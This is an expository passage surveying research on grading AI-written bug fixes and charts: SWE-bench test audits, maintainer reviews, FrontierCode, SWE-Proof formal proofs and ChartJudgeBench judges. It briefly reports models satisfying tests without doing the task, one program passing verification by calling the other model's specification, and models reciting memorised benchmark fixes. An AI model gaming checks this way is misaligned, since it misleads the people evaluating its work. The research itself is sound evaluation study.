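The team found that some of the added tests, on 53 of the 500 tasks, were too strict because they depended on details of the reference fix. It revised or removed those checks before counting the 2,184 rejected patches. Excluding the 53 tasks lowers the count to 1,683, or 15.2% of the 11,041.

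Even the lower figure is accurate only if all the remaining tests are fair. Two of the researchers examined 100 rejected patches and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes, but they classified the errors without independently checking that each patch was wrong.

One of their examples shows how hard it can be to decide whether a patch is correct. An issue asked to change how Django passes a password to PostgreSQL's command-line program. The new method accepts only text, so the reference fix converts the password to text first. The original test used a text password, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. A test with a numeric password rejects them. But the issue asked only for the change of method, so it is debatable whether a fix has to handle numeric passwords.

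Harder tasks don't necessarily have better tests. Yu, Cao and colleagues repeated the exercise on 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark where the best agent then scored 45.9%. Their tests lowered the average score by 16.5 points, slightly more than on SWE-bench Verified.

### Audits of fixes that failed

It is harder to show that tests rejected a correct fix than that they accepted a wrong one, because a patch that fails may simply be wrong. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) used model judges to find tests that check details the issue doesn't specify and can therefore reject correct fixes.

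One example is a Django form field for choosing dates, which crashed when it received a very large year, month or day. According to the issue, the field should no longer crash, but the hidden test requires it to return the exact text "0-0-0". A fix that returns the submitted values, as the field already does for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol read each issue and its hidden tests, but not the reference fix, and judged whether a reasonable correct fix could fail the tests. The study flagged a task only if both judges said it could. On tasks set aside for checking the judges, they flagged 100 of the 112 that human reviewers had found too strict and four of the 94 that appeared to be fine. These were clear cases, so the error rates may be higher on borderline tasks.

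The judges flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. On average, 31% of the top 30 submissions solved a flagged task, compared with 88% for an unflagged task. Strict tests could explain this gap, but so could greater difficulty.

To separate the two explanations, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 relax the tests on the flagged tasks. Each relaxed version still had to fail on the unfixed code, pass with the reference fix and accept the patches that had already passed. They then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the issue itself, and 1,331 of them (61%) passed.

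Relaxing any test will let more patches through, so the study included a control. On 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged, the researchers told the model to loosen one requirement. This let through 120 of 417 failed patches, or 29%. Five tasks accounted for 96 of the 120. On four of those five, the patches the researchers inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one, so the original tests had correctly rejected them.

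The difference between 61% and 29% is good evidence that many of the flagged tests are too strict, but it doesn't show that all 1,331 patches are correct. One relaxed test accepts any absolute file path that names the program `pylint`, including wrong ones. The model that relaxed the tests was also one of the two judges that had flagged them. If all 1,331 patches counted as correct, each of the top 30 submissions would gain 33 to 60 tasks. Aggarwal and Hu describe these gains as an upper bound.

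### Why the audits' rates can't be pooled

The percentages look comparable, but they have different denominators:

| Audit | Patches examined | Result |
|---|---|---:|
| Yu, Zhu and colleagues | 584 that passed, on 26 tasks with weak tests | 92 wrong (15.7%) |
| Yu, Cao and colleagues | 11,041 that passed, on all tasks | 2,184 rejected by stronger tests (19.8%) |
| Aggarwal and Hu, flagged tasks | 2,186 that failed, on 108 tasks | 1,331 passed relaxed tests (61%) |
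| Aggarwal and Hu, control | 417 that failed, on 79 tasks | 120 passed relaxed tests (29%) |

The rejection rate depends heavily on which patches are counted. When Yu, Cao and colleagues applied the UTBoost tests to their own 11,041 patches, the tests rejected 105, or 1.0%. The 15.7% rate is much higher mainly because it covers only tasks already known to have weak tests.

The rates also cover different sets of patches. If the stronger tests are right, the 19.8% estimates the accepted-error rate, which is the share of accepted patches that are wrong. The 61% covers only rejected patches on tasks that the judges flagged as suspicious. Neither rate is the test suite's sensitivity or specificity, which are calculated over all the correct patches or all the wrong ones.

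Subtracting the 2,184 patches and adding the 1,331 would not correct a leaderboard, because the two studies set different standards for a fair test. One added requirements, such as support for numeric passwords, that the other might relax. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, reviewed 33 studies and benchmarks and decided against calculating an overall error rate, because the studies drew their patches from different populations and checked them in different ways.

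### Why OpenAI gave up the benchmark

By February 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to limits of the models or flaws in the benchmark, so it selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task.

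They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one task was to make the program `pyreverse` use Python's type hints in its diagrams, but the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions. A correct fix that uses another name fails at the import, before any test runs.

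In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that weren't in the description. For example, one developer's change to a maths library had resolved three issues, but the task described only one of them. Models often fixed that issue correctly and then failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI chose because a strong model had trouble with them. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. A model that solved every other task and none of those 82 would score 83.6%, so the leading models were already close to the highest score one could expect from ability alone.

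Models can exceed that limit if they have seen the answers, which was OpenAI's other reason for giving up the benchmark. The projects, issues and fixes are all public, so they can end up in training data. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task in conversations of up to 15 turns. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash recited the fix, including line numbers.

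Memorised answers are most useful when the tests are too strict. On one Django task, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 passed, and its written reasoning showed that it had memorised the parameter from the release notes for a later version of Django. In total, it solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training. The examples show that this exposure happened, but OpenAI did not estimate how many points it added to any model's score.

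OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and then withdrew that recommendation after a second audit, which it describes in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated review with a final human check found 200 broken tasks, and a separate panel of engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, some because their tests were too strict and others because an incomplete fix could pass.

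### What passing the tests leaves open

Even fair and thorough tests don't show whether a project would accept a patch. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. Maintainers decide which changes enter a project. The four reviewed 296 patches by five models for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

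The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had accepted, and would have accepted only 68%. To allow for this strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers would accept a model's patches on 34% of the tasks, for example, its adjusted rate is 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance rates still averaged 24 percentage points below test scores, and maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

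Some rejections were about quality, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's conventions. Others were for patches that broke something else or didn't fix the issue, so the tests had missed a functional error. GPT-5 did worse on code quality than the Anthropic models in the study.

The conditions were somewhat artificial, because the maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks and the models had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after feedback. METR suggests that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current models may do better.

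METR also looked for correct patches that the tests had rejected. Maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches for 27 tasks and found a valid one for only one task, which seems to conflict with the 61% in Aggarwal and Hu's study. The results differ partly because Aggarwal and Hu looked only at tasks whose tests seemed too strict, and partly because maintainers may reject a patch that behaves correctly. METR's sample is too small to give a reliable rate.

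Models trained or selected on tests that they can see may also satisfy those tests without doing the task.

Some newer benchmarks try to grade what a maintainer would look for. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, released the first version of its FrontierCode benchmark in June 2026. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks and the criteria (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Besides running hidden tests, the grader runs the project's own build and style checks and limits how much of the code a patch may change. A model judge then reviews the code's quality.

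The model must also write its own tests, which have to fail on the original code, because a test that passes on the broken version can't detect the bug. Another language model can adapt the hidden tests to the patch before they run, so that they don't reject correct fixes that use different names or wording, such as fix B. Each task's author also checks for both kinds of grading error by trying to get a deliberately wrong solution accepted and an unusual but correct one rejected.

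A patch that fails any essential criterion scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets. One task asked for a new function to print all of a program's warnings. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The output was correct, but the patch failed an essential criterion because a later change to the function might affect only the first line. A behavioural test would accept this patch, and some developers would disagree that it deserves a zero.

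Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) places more weight on thoroughness. If an issue reports a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a parallel part, the model has to find and fix both. When the benchmark was released in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score in Cognition's comparison, 45.5%, down from 54.6% on version 1.1. Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. These scores are weighted, so they aren't the share of patches that maintainers would accept.

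FrontierCode evaluates code more fully than tests alone, but outsiders can't easily audit it because Cognition keeps the tasks private to stop models from training on them. Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement over SWE-bench Pro, but in one place they describe it as fewer wrong solutions accepted, and in another as fewer wrong solutions accepted and fewer correct ones rejected. A model judge also grades some of the criteria, and it can make errors when reading code.

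### What it costs

Setting up the environments takes the most labour, according to Jiang, Lo and Liu. Old versions of a project need matching versions of the language and of every library. For each task in Longtail-SWE, an AI agent worked out how to install the project and run its tests, and the team then repeated the process in a clean container. Agents then repaired the tests and descriptions of 237 tasks, in an average of 4.2 rounds each. After a further review, the team still had to discard 35 of them.

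The environment also has to be secure, because a generated program could delete files or send data elsewhere. For HumanEval, OpenAI ran the programs in isolated containers behind a firewall.

Flaky tests, which sometimes fail even though the code hasn't changed, are another problem. They may depend on timing or a network connection. A patch must pass every test, so if a task has 100 tests and each fails by chance once in 1,000 runs, a correct fix will be rejected about 10% of the time. Differences between environments can also cause a correct fix to be rejected. OpenAI found that some tests in the original SWE-bench could fail because of the operating system or the Python version. When Aggarwal and Hu regraded the failed patches, they therefore reran the original tests too, and didn't count a patch as newly accepted if they couldn't reproduce its failure.

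The UTBoost audit needed 300 hours of test runs, and generating the tests cost about $1.60 per task. A smaller suite can be nearly as good if the tests are well chosen. Liu and colleagues cut their average of 764 tests per problem to 16 and still caught a similar share of the wrong programs. SWE-Proof, a later audit of passing patches, uses machine-checked proofs to cover inputs that no test includes.

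Expert time is the largest expense. SWE-bench Verified took about 5,100 reviews, three for each of 1,699 tasks, and the 2026 audit of 138 tasks added at least 828 more. FrontierCode's developers spent over 40 hours on each task, or more than 6,000 hours for the 150 tasks in the first version. Most of this work is done only once. After the environment and tests exist, grading another patch takes only computer time, unless some criteria also need a model judge.

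## Bug fixes graded by machine-checked proof: SWE-Proof

Unlike tests, a machine-checked proof can cover every permitted input. The formal specification it relies on usually has two parts. The precondition states which inputs are permitted, and the postcondition states what the program must do with them. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Goedel-Code-Prover*, write the claim to prove in this form, where C is the program, P the precondition and Q the postcondition:

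for every input x, if P(x) is true, then Q(x, C(x)) is true

For the `average` function from the sensor example, the precondition could be that `readings` is a list of numbers and missing values. The postcondition could be that the function returns the mean of the numbers if there are any, and otherwise raises a ValueError.

Fix A checks that `readings` isn't empty and later divides by the length of `values`. Proving it correct requires showing that `values` is never empty at that point. The check doesn't guarantee this, because every reading may be missing, so there is no proof. Fix B checks `values` itself. If `values` is empty, the function raises the error. Otherwise, the division gives the mean. This argument covers lists of every length. Fix B's different error message doesn't matter, because the specification doesn't mention the wording.

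### Solvers and proof checkers

Some verification tools search for the proof automatically. Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, turns a program and its specification into logical formulas and passes them to a solver called Z3. The programmer must still supply hints, such as loop invariants, statements that stay true each time a loop repeats. Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, found that small changes in how a proof is organised can determine whether the solver succeeds, even when the mathematics is simple.

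In Lean, a person or a model usually writes the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. If the proof is incomplete, Lean shows what remains to be proved, which helps a model with its next attempt. Li and colleagues chose Lean over Dafny for this reason. Lean also requires trusting less software, because a wrong proof can get through only if the kernel has a bug, whereas a solver-based tool relies on both the solver and the translation into formulas.

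With either method, a failed proof attempt doesn't show that the program is wrong. The solver may have run out of time, or the author may not have found the proof.

### From a plotting bug to a proof

*SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, September 2026) applied these methods to all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. For each task, language-model agents wrote a specification, an implementation and a proof in three languages: Lean, Nagini (Python with annotations that a solver checks) and Velvet (a small language inside Lean that also uses a solver).

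SWE-Proof's main example is a bug in matplotlib, a Python plotting library. A user reported that when a histogram is drawn as an outline, the axis doesn't always extend far enough to show all of it. This happened because matplotlib drops some points from an outline to draw it faster, and it was calculating the plot's limits from the points that remained.

The specification describes a tight bounding box, which is the smallest rectangle that contains every point. The function may return "no box" only if there are no points. Otherwise it must return four numbers (left, right, bottom and top) that meet two conditions:

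- Every point (x, y) satisfies left ≤ x ≤ right and bottom ≤ y ≤ top.
- At least one point has x = left, one has x = right, one has y = bottom and one has y = top.

Suppose the highest point of a histogram is at 9. A box with its top at 5 breaks the first condition. A box with its top at 100 contains every point, but it breaks the second condition because no point is at that height.

The new code calls an existing function that returns the outline's points and has a setting to keep all of them. The fix doesn't change that function, so the agents didn't verify it. They assumed that with this setting the function returns exactly the original points in their original order, and added this assumption as an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof.

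The implementation then goes through the points and widens the box where necessary. In Python, the same steps would be:

```python
def bounds(points):
    if not points:
        return None
    left = right = points[0][0]
    bottom = top = points[0][1]
    for x, y in points[1:]:
        left, right = min(left, x), max(right, x)
        bottom, top = min(bottom, y), max(top, y)
    return left, right, bottom, top
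```

One can prove this correct by showing that the box is always tight around the points read so far, meaning that it contains them all and each side touches at least one. This is true after the first point, when the box is just that point. If the next point is inside the box, the box doesn't change. If it is outside, one or two sides move out to meet it, so the box still contains the earlier points and each side still touches a point. After the last point, the box is tight around all the points, which by the axiom are the whole outline.

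The same argument fails for the buggy version because it produces a tight box around the simplified outline, which may no longer include the highest point.

### Checking the specification

A specification that permits any result would be useless for grading because even a buggy program could satisfy it. Ma and colleagues therefore wrote a version of each program with the original bug and required it to fail verification under the same specification. All 1,709 buggy versions failed, counting all three languages and the tasks with more than one bug.

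This is the most important check, but a specification can rule out the reported bug and still allow others. If the matplotlib specification had only the first condition, it would reject the buggy version but accept any box that was big enough. The pipeline therefore also makes small changes to the correct implementation, such as replacing one operator, and requires at least 80% of the altered versions to fail. Overall, about 99% did.

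Model auditors then try to write wrong programs that satisfy the specification. One Django task needed only one new line, which clears an object's identifier after the object is deleted from the database. An early specification for this task accepted two wrong programs that used information the real code could get only through an extra database query. The team rewrote the specification so that programs could no longer read that information.

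Other checks look for specifications that are too strict. Correct programs written differently must also pass verification, and the original developer's fix must pass the hidden tests. The pipeline tests the axioms by running the real functions on generated inputs. It also compares each verified implementation with the repaired Python code, usually on at least 100,000 inputs.

### How many passing patches were wrong

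Claude Opus 4.8, given only the issue and the code, passed the hidden tests on 425 of 500 tasks (85.0%). An audit of those patches overturned 134 of the 425 passes (31.5%), lowering the score to 291 tasks (58.2%). Ma and colleagues report the overturned share as 26.8% of the passing patches, but 26.8 is the drop in the score in percentage points. Added tests rejected 19.8% of the leaderboard patches that Yu, Cao and colleagues examined.

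A model, not the proof checker, found these errors by reading the formal specification and searching for an input on which the patch behaved wrongly. The audit counted a finding only if running the code confirmed that the patch failed and the reference fix did not. But a patch can differ from the reference fix without being wrong, so the true number of errors depends on what the issue required. The paper's results tables include this audit, but one appendix says that nobody had run it.

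On SWE-bench Pro, whose fixes are about ten times as large, the same kind of audit cut the model's score from 61.2% to 17.4%.

### What a correct specification adds

The table shows how often Opus 4.8's patches passed the hidden tests on the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Figures for formal specifications are averages over the three languages.

| What the model received besides the issue and the code | Passed |
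|---|---:|
| Nothing | 85.0% |
| A verifier and an instruction to write its own specification | 84.8% |
| The functions and files to change | 88.2% |
| A correct formal specification and a verifier | 95.1% |
| Correct requirements in structured English, with no verifier | 97.8% |

A correct formal specification raised the score by about ten points, partly by revealing where to make the change. Providing only the location gave a score of 88.2% in the main results and an average of 92.3% over four runs in an appendix, so beyond revealing the location, the specification added perhaps three to seven points.

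The English requirements, which listed the required behaviour in numbered sentences without any proof, gave the highest score. The model evidently benefited from a correct statement of what the code should do, and the statement didn't have to be formal.

Ma and colleagues argue that formal specifications are still better, because nearly all the patches written from them also came with a verified implementation. Requiring a verified implementation lowered the score by only 0.9 points, while auditing the patches written from the English requirements lowered it by 17.8. But these are different checks, and the team never ran the audit on patches with verified implementations, so it is unknown how many it would have overturned.

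Some specifications also contain information that the issue doesn't. In one scikit-learn issue, the reporter complains that a list of probability thresholds can start with a value above 1, and suggests limiting the values to 1. The developers instead set the first value to infinity, and the hidden tests require that. A specification that leads to a passing patch has to mention infinity, so it gives the model an answer that contradicts the reporter's suggestion. The team documents between 11 and 37 such cases, depending on the language.

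The model gained nothing from writing its own specification. It could almost always write an implementation that satisfied the specification, but the specification often left out part of the required behaviour. In one run, Nagini verified 498 of 500 implementations, but 69 of the accompanying patches failed the hidden tests.

To study this separately, the team asked the model for a specification without a patch and had three model auditors examine it. Averaged over the languages, 56% of the specifications passed. The most common problem was faithfulness, with 42.5% omitting something the auditors thought the task required. Results also varied between runs. In four runs with Nagini, the model's specification passed every time on 24% of the tasks, never on 28%, and sometimes on the rest.

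### Does proof remove the need for judgement?

Proof is attractive because nobody has to trust a model's opinion of the code. But a proof shows only that the code satisfies its specification, so somebody still has to decide whether the specification is right.

For example, Opus 4.8 wrote a specification for the Django date field that crashed on very large years. The specification required some fallback value instead of a crash, and Opus 4.8's implementation passed verification on the first attempt. Its patch stopped the crash but returned the submitted values, so it failed the hidden test, which requires the exact text "0-0-0".

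In another run, the model wrote a similar specification for this task, and all three auditors rejected it as unfaithful because it didn't require "0-0-0". The auditors, unlike the model, had seen the reference fix. Grading by proof against a specification that requires "0-0-0" would reject the same reasonable fixes as the test, which Aggarwal and Hu consider too strict.

This problem may affect many tasks, because Ma and colleagues designed their specifications so that any program that satisfies them should pass the hidden tests. If a test requires a detail that the issue doesn't mention, the specification must require it too. The 56% may therefore understate how often the model's specifications matched the request.

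The axioms can also be false. The Nagini versions of the 500 tasks rely on 264 axioms, the Velvet versions on 80 and the Lean versions on only three, because Lean can often define the unchanged function or prove the result for any function in its place. SWE-Proof recorded 25.7 million observations of the real functions and found no violation of an axiom in the final benchmark. This is strong evidence, but it comes from testing a sample of inputs, a limitation that proof was supposed to overcome.

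The verified program also differs from the patch that runs. The matplotlib proof is about a Lean program that uses exact fractions, while matplotlib uses floating-point numbers, which are rounded and can include a special "not a number" value. The proof covers neither the rounding nor this value. For Lean and Velvet, even the comparison with the real code used another translation, which an agent had written in Python.

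When the model submits a verified implementation and a patch, three model judges decide whether the two do the same thing. Across 11 runs, the judges rejected only 24 of 4,987 submissions. There may have been few mismatches to find, since the patches had already passed the hidden tests, but the low rejection rate is little evidence that the judges would catch one.

Proof can still make grading easier if the specification is much simpler than the code, as when a short definition of "sorted" is used to check a long sorting program. But the bug fixes in SWE-bench Verified are usually simpler than their specifications. The median fix changes seven lines, while the median file containing the specification and its reference implementation has between 100 and 151 lines, depending on the language. For many of these bugs, a person could probably check the fix faster than the specification.

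### When two models formalise the same text

If a request had only one reasonable formal reading, two models working separately should arrive at equivalent specifications. Maji tested this in *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (November 2026), using numerical conditions, such as a minimum age, from 96 clinical trials. One model turned a trial's conditions into a Dafny specification. A second model, without seeing the first model's thresholds, wrote a program from the same text to decide whether a patient was eligible. Dafny then checked whether the program satisfied the specification.

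A small difference in interpretation is enough to make this fail. If one model interprets a condition as "over 18" and the other as "18 or over", the two conditions give different results for patients who are exactly 18.

When GPT-4.1-mini wrote both the specification and the program, the program satisfied the specification in 59.3% of usable cases. When GPT-5.6-luna wrote the specification and GPT-5.4-mini wrote the program, the rate was 34.4%, and in 42.7% of cases the models gave contradictory thresholds for the same quantity.

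Agreement fell as the number of conditions grew. For GPT-4.1-mini, it was 79% with one to three conditions and 15% with eight or more, though only 13 trials had that many. Some decline is inevitable because a single difference causes a failure. If two readings had a 90% chance of agreeing on each condition, independent of the others, they would agree on all eight conditions 43% of the time.

These rates probably exaggerate how much models disagree, because the first model was told to read the text literally and the second to work out what the trial's designers intended. Each program also had only one attempt. Without human labels, nobody knows which model was right when they differed, or whether both were wrong when they agreed.

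An earlier version of the experiment shows how misleading a successful check can be. Maji gave both models the same list of conditions, already extracted from the text, and 50 of 52 programs verified on the first attempt. But both models would have copied any mistake in the list. Similarly, when one model writes both a specification and the code to satisfy it, a single misreading of the request can end up in both. In the main experiment, one program passed by calling the other model's specification to get the answer.

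### What can be verified today, and at what cost

Proof works best for algorithms with a clear mathematical definition of the right answer. Wesselink and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 to verify 37 published algorithms in Dafny, mostly for graphs, which are networks of points and links. One was the Hopcroft–Tarjan test for whether a graph stays connected after any two points are removed. Many proofs took a few hours to a few days of work with Claude.

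A person reviewed each specification before the proof began, and a tool then locked it so the model couldn't change it without permission. The lock also covered every definition the specification used, because weakening a definition would weaken the specification without changing its text. The project left out memory management and other low-level details.

Much smaller models can also prove small programs correct. Li and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model that proved 62.0% of 427 tasks in Lean, ranging from introductory exercises to classical algorithms. The model received both the specification and the program in Lean.

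Ordinary software is harder to specify. In SWE-bench Pro, Ma and colleagues could not write a usable specification for 22 of the 266 Python tasks in any of the three formal languages. Sixteen of these only renamed or moved code, so the old and new code computed the same values. The others changed things such as how a function is called or what it does outside the program. On the 242 tasks for which every version passed the checks, a correct formal specification didn't help Opus 4.8. It passed the tests on 56–60% of these tasks with a specification and 61.2% without one.

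SWE-Proof also starts from a known correct fix, which the agents use to write the specification. That is fine for a benchmark, but a developer with a new bug has no such fix, so the specification must come from a person or from a model given only the request.

On SWE-bench Verified, checking a finished proof took an average of 6 seconds with Velvet, 10.5 with Lean and 26 with Nagini. For both benchmarks together, verifying the released implementations took 8.4 hours of computing, while running the correct and incorrect programs written to test the specifications took 87 hours. Opus 4.8 used about 200,000 input tokens to fix a bug without a specification. When it also wrote its own Nagini specification, it used about 438,000, but the share of patches that passed the tests did not increase.

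## Charts redrawn as code and graded by vision models

In chart-to-code generation, a model receives an image of a chart, such as a bar chart from a paper, and writes code that redraws it, usually with Python's matplotlib plotting library. This is useful because many charts circulate as plain images, which are hard to edit or update. A redrawn chart doesn't come with tests, as a bug fix does, and its quality shows mainly in the rendered picture, so developers often have a vision-language model grade it.

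### Execution, extracted elements and a judge's score

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *From Charts to Code*, introduced a benchmark called Chart2Code. Of its 2,186 tasks, 863 ask for a copy of a chart (sometimes with new data), 1,010 ask for an edit, such as an added trend line, and 313 ask for a chart from a long table. The grading has three layers:

- The execution rate is the number of programs that run and produce an image, divided by the number of tasks.
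- An element comparison checks what the program drew. Running matplotlib code creates a Figure object in memory that holds every bar, line and label. A script extracts these elements from the generated chart and the reference chart and compares them on colour, grid, layout, legend, visual style, data, text and chart type.
- A model judge, GPT-5-mini, gives scores from 0 to 100, once from reading the two programs and once from looking at the two images.

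Several element scores are F1 scores, which combine the share of generated elements that match the reference with the share of reference elements that the program reproduced. If the reference has four labels, the new chart has five, and three match, these shares are 60% and 75%. Their harmonic mean, the F1 score, is 67%.

The table shows results for the editing tasks. The last three columns are scores out of 100.

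| Model that wrote the code | Code that ran | Element comparison | Judge reading the code | Judge viewing the images |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.2% | 70.8 | 72.2 | 33.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 96.0% | 70.9 | 75.7 | 33.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90.2% | 63.7 | 66.5 | 25.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 74.6% | 59.3 | 49.0 | 16.7 |

A high execution rate is weak evidence of good charts. In *ChartJudgeBench*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) checked 200 first attempts by four leading models. Of these, 186 produced an image, but only 27 were correct.

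The low image scores support the same conclusion, but the columns have different scales. The image judge can give a chart zero for several major errors, while the element comparison gives partial credit. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 plotted random numbers instead of the chart's data. Its chart scored 46 on the element comparison, largely for matching text and chart types, and 0 with the image judge.

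The averages also leave out programs that failed to run. On the 36 tasks that supplied a data table as text, the small model Molmo-7B-D produced only one program that ran. Its element score of 70.3 on that chart beat Gemini 3 Pro's average of 69.2 over all 36. Counting failed programs as zero would avoid this.

Each grading layer can miss errors that another catches. In a grouped bar chart that Claude Sonnet 4 redrew, one bar's value was 212 in one version and 218 in the other. GPT-5-mini flagged the difference when grading the code and gave the data 65 points, but it gave the data 95 when grading the images. The element comparison gave the legend zero, although both charts had the same legend entries above the plots.

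An element comparison can also pass a chart that is visibly wrong. In this invented example, the program cuts off the tallest bar:

```python
fig, ax = plt.subplots()
ax.bar(["2023", "2024", "2025"], [40, 70, 100])
ax.set_ylim(0, 90)
```

The vertical axis stops at 90, so a reader can't see that the last bar should reach 100. But a script that extracts the bar heights returns 40, 70 and 100, the same as in the reference.

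*MM-ReCoder* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a chart with overlapping text gets full marks from rules that check its type, layout, text and colour. That project trains a model to write chart code, so it adds a model judge to the training reward:

reward = (1 − α − β) · format + α · rules + β · judge

The format term is 1 if the answer has the required layout, and α and β weight the other two terms. The judge, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, compares the two images on six aspects, including clarity. Such a judge's error rate affects training as well as benchmark scores, because a lenient judge rewards flawed charts.

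### Pairs of charts with one planted flaw

ChartJudgeBench tests the judges themselves. Its first part has 1,003 pairs, each with a good chart and a copy that has one flaw. Gemini 3 Pro added the flaws by editing the code of 809 charts, following detailed instructions for seven types of flaw. Five experts then filtered the 5,180 candidate pairs, keeping only those with a single clear defect. The judge sees only the two images and picks the better one.

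Each judge sees every pair in both orders and gets credit only if it picks the better chart both times. Random guessing scores 25% (½ × ½), and always picking the same position scores 0%, because that pick is right in one order and wrong in the other. The scores are therefore lower than ordinary single-pass accuracy, which also credits picks that would be wrong if the charts were swapped.

Gemini 3 Pro scored 95.0% and GPT-5.2 scored 79.7%. The 26 judges averaged 35.3%, and ten scored below 25%. DeepSeek-VL, a small, old model, picked the first chart 99.9% of the time and scored 0.2%.

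| Planted flaw | Average of 26 judges | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Axis cuts off the highest values | 27.7% | 79.4% | 92.9% |
| Chart squashed or squeezed | 28.9% | 66.5% | 89.0% |
| Lines or markers too heavy or too faint | 30.6% | 79.5% | 98.9% |
| Badly placed legend, title or subplot | 35.7% | 82.5% | 90.9% |
| Overlapping text | 36.3% | 77.1% | 96.2% |
| Data series missing from the plot | 38.6% | 82.9% | 98.8% |
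| Confusing or faint colours | 49.2% | 89.7% | 98.3% |

The judges most often missed the cut-off axis, which is also one of the most serious flaws because it hides data. The flaws in the next two rows are partly matters of taste.

Some low scores mostly reflect unusable answers rather than poor vision. MiMo-VL-RL, a small reasoning model, scored 27.7%, but 62% of its answers contained no readable verdict, often because it reached the length limit while still reasoning. About 10% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers had the same problem.

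### Accepting or rejecting a single chart

A developer often has one chart and needs to know whether it is good enough. The second part of ChartJudgeBench has 650 such cases, 315 copies of a chart and 335 edits. Five experts labelled each case "accept" or "reject", and about half of the charts are correct. An edit passes only if it follows the instruction and leaves everything else unchanged. The judge sees the original chart and the new one, plus the instruction if there is one.

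| Judge | Pairs | Correct copies accepted | Wrong copies rejected | Correct edits accepted | Wrong edits rejected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.0% | 93.6% | 57.9% | 95.1% | 64.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.7% | 64.7% | 83.7% | 90.7% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 68.9% | 61.5% | 81.1% | 84.0% | 54.6% |
| Seed1.6-VL | 64.5% | 57.0% | 83.7% | 65.6% | 75.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.6% | 72.1% | 56.1% | 87.7% | 35.7% |
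| LLaVA-Critic-R1 | 7.8% | 98.1% | 9.4% | 77.3% | 32.6% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same accuracy on copies, 75.6% and 74.3%, but they erred in opposite directions. Gemini 3 Pro accepted 42% of the wrong copies, while GPT-5.2 rejected 35% of the correct ones. Both were lenient on edits, as were most of the other judges. On average, the 26 judges accepted 82% of the correct edits and rejected only 42% of the wrong ones.

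The share of accepted charts that are flawed depends on how many charts were flawed to begin with. Of the 186 rendered charts in the sample of first attempts, 27 were correct and 159 were flawed. At its error rates for copies, Gemini 3 Pro would accept about 25 of the correct charts and 67 of the flawed ones, so about 73% of the charts it accepted would be flawed. GPT-5.2 would accept about 17 correct and 26 flawed charts, so about 60% of its accepted charts would be flawed.

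Judges often checked whether an edit followed the instruction but overlooked its side effects. When a user asked to move the legend to the top left corner, Gemini 3 Pro accepted the result because the legend was there, although it now covered a bar and its labels. GPT-5.2 correctly rejected a chart whose title had moved to the bottom as asked but overlapped the axis label.

In these cases, ten computer science undergraduates agreed with the expert labels much more often than the best model judges did, on 95.6% of the copies and 89.3% of the edits.

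### Training, repeated votes and examples

Wu and colleagues report that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding outputs that score well, can make judges more lenient. LLaVA-Critic-R1 accepted 72.2% of edits, while its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accepted 48.7%. It was also slightly worse than the base model at telling correct edits from incorrect ones, with a Youden's J of 0.10 compared with 0.15.

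MiMo-VL, with its reasoning switched off, is a clearer case of a model becoming more lenient without changing how well it separates correct edits from wrong ones. After reinforcement learning, it accepted 79% of correct edits, up from 60%, but rejected 55% of wrong ones, down from 74%, so its J stayed at 0.34.

The effect isn't consistent, though. With reasoning switched on, the same training raised the share of wrong copies that MiMo-VL rejected from 67% to 72%. All of these models have about seven billion parameters, so the results may not apply to larger judges.

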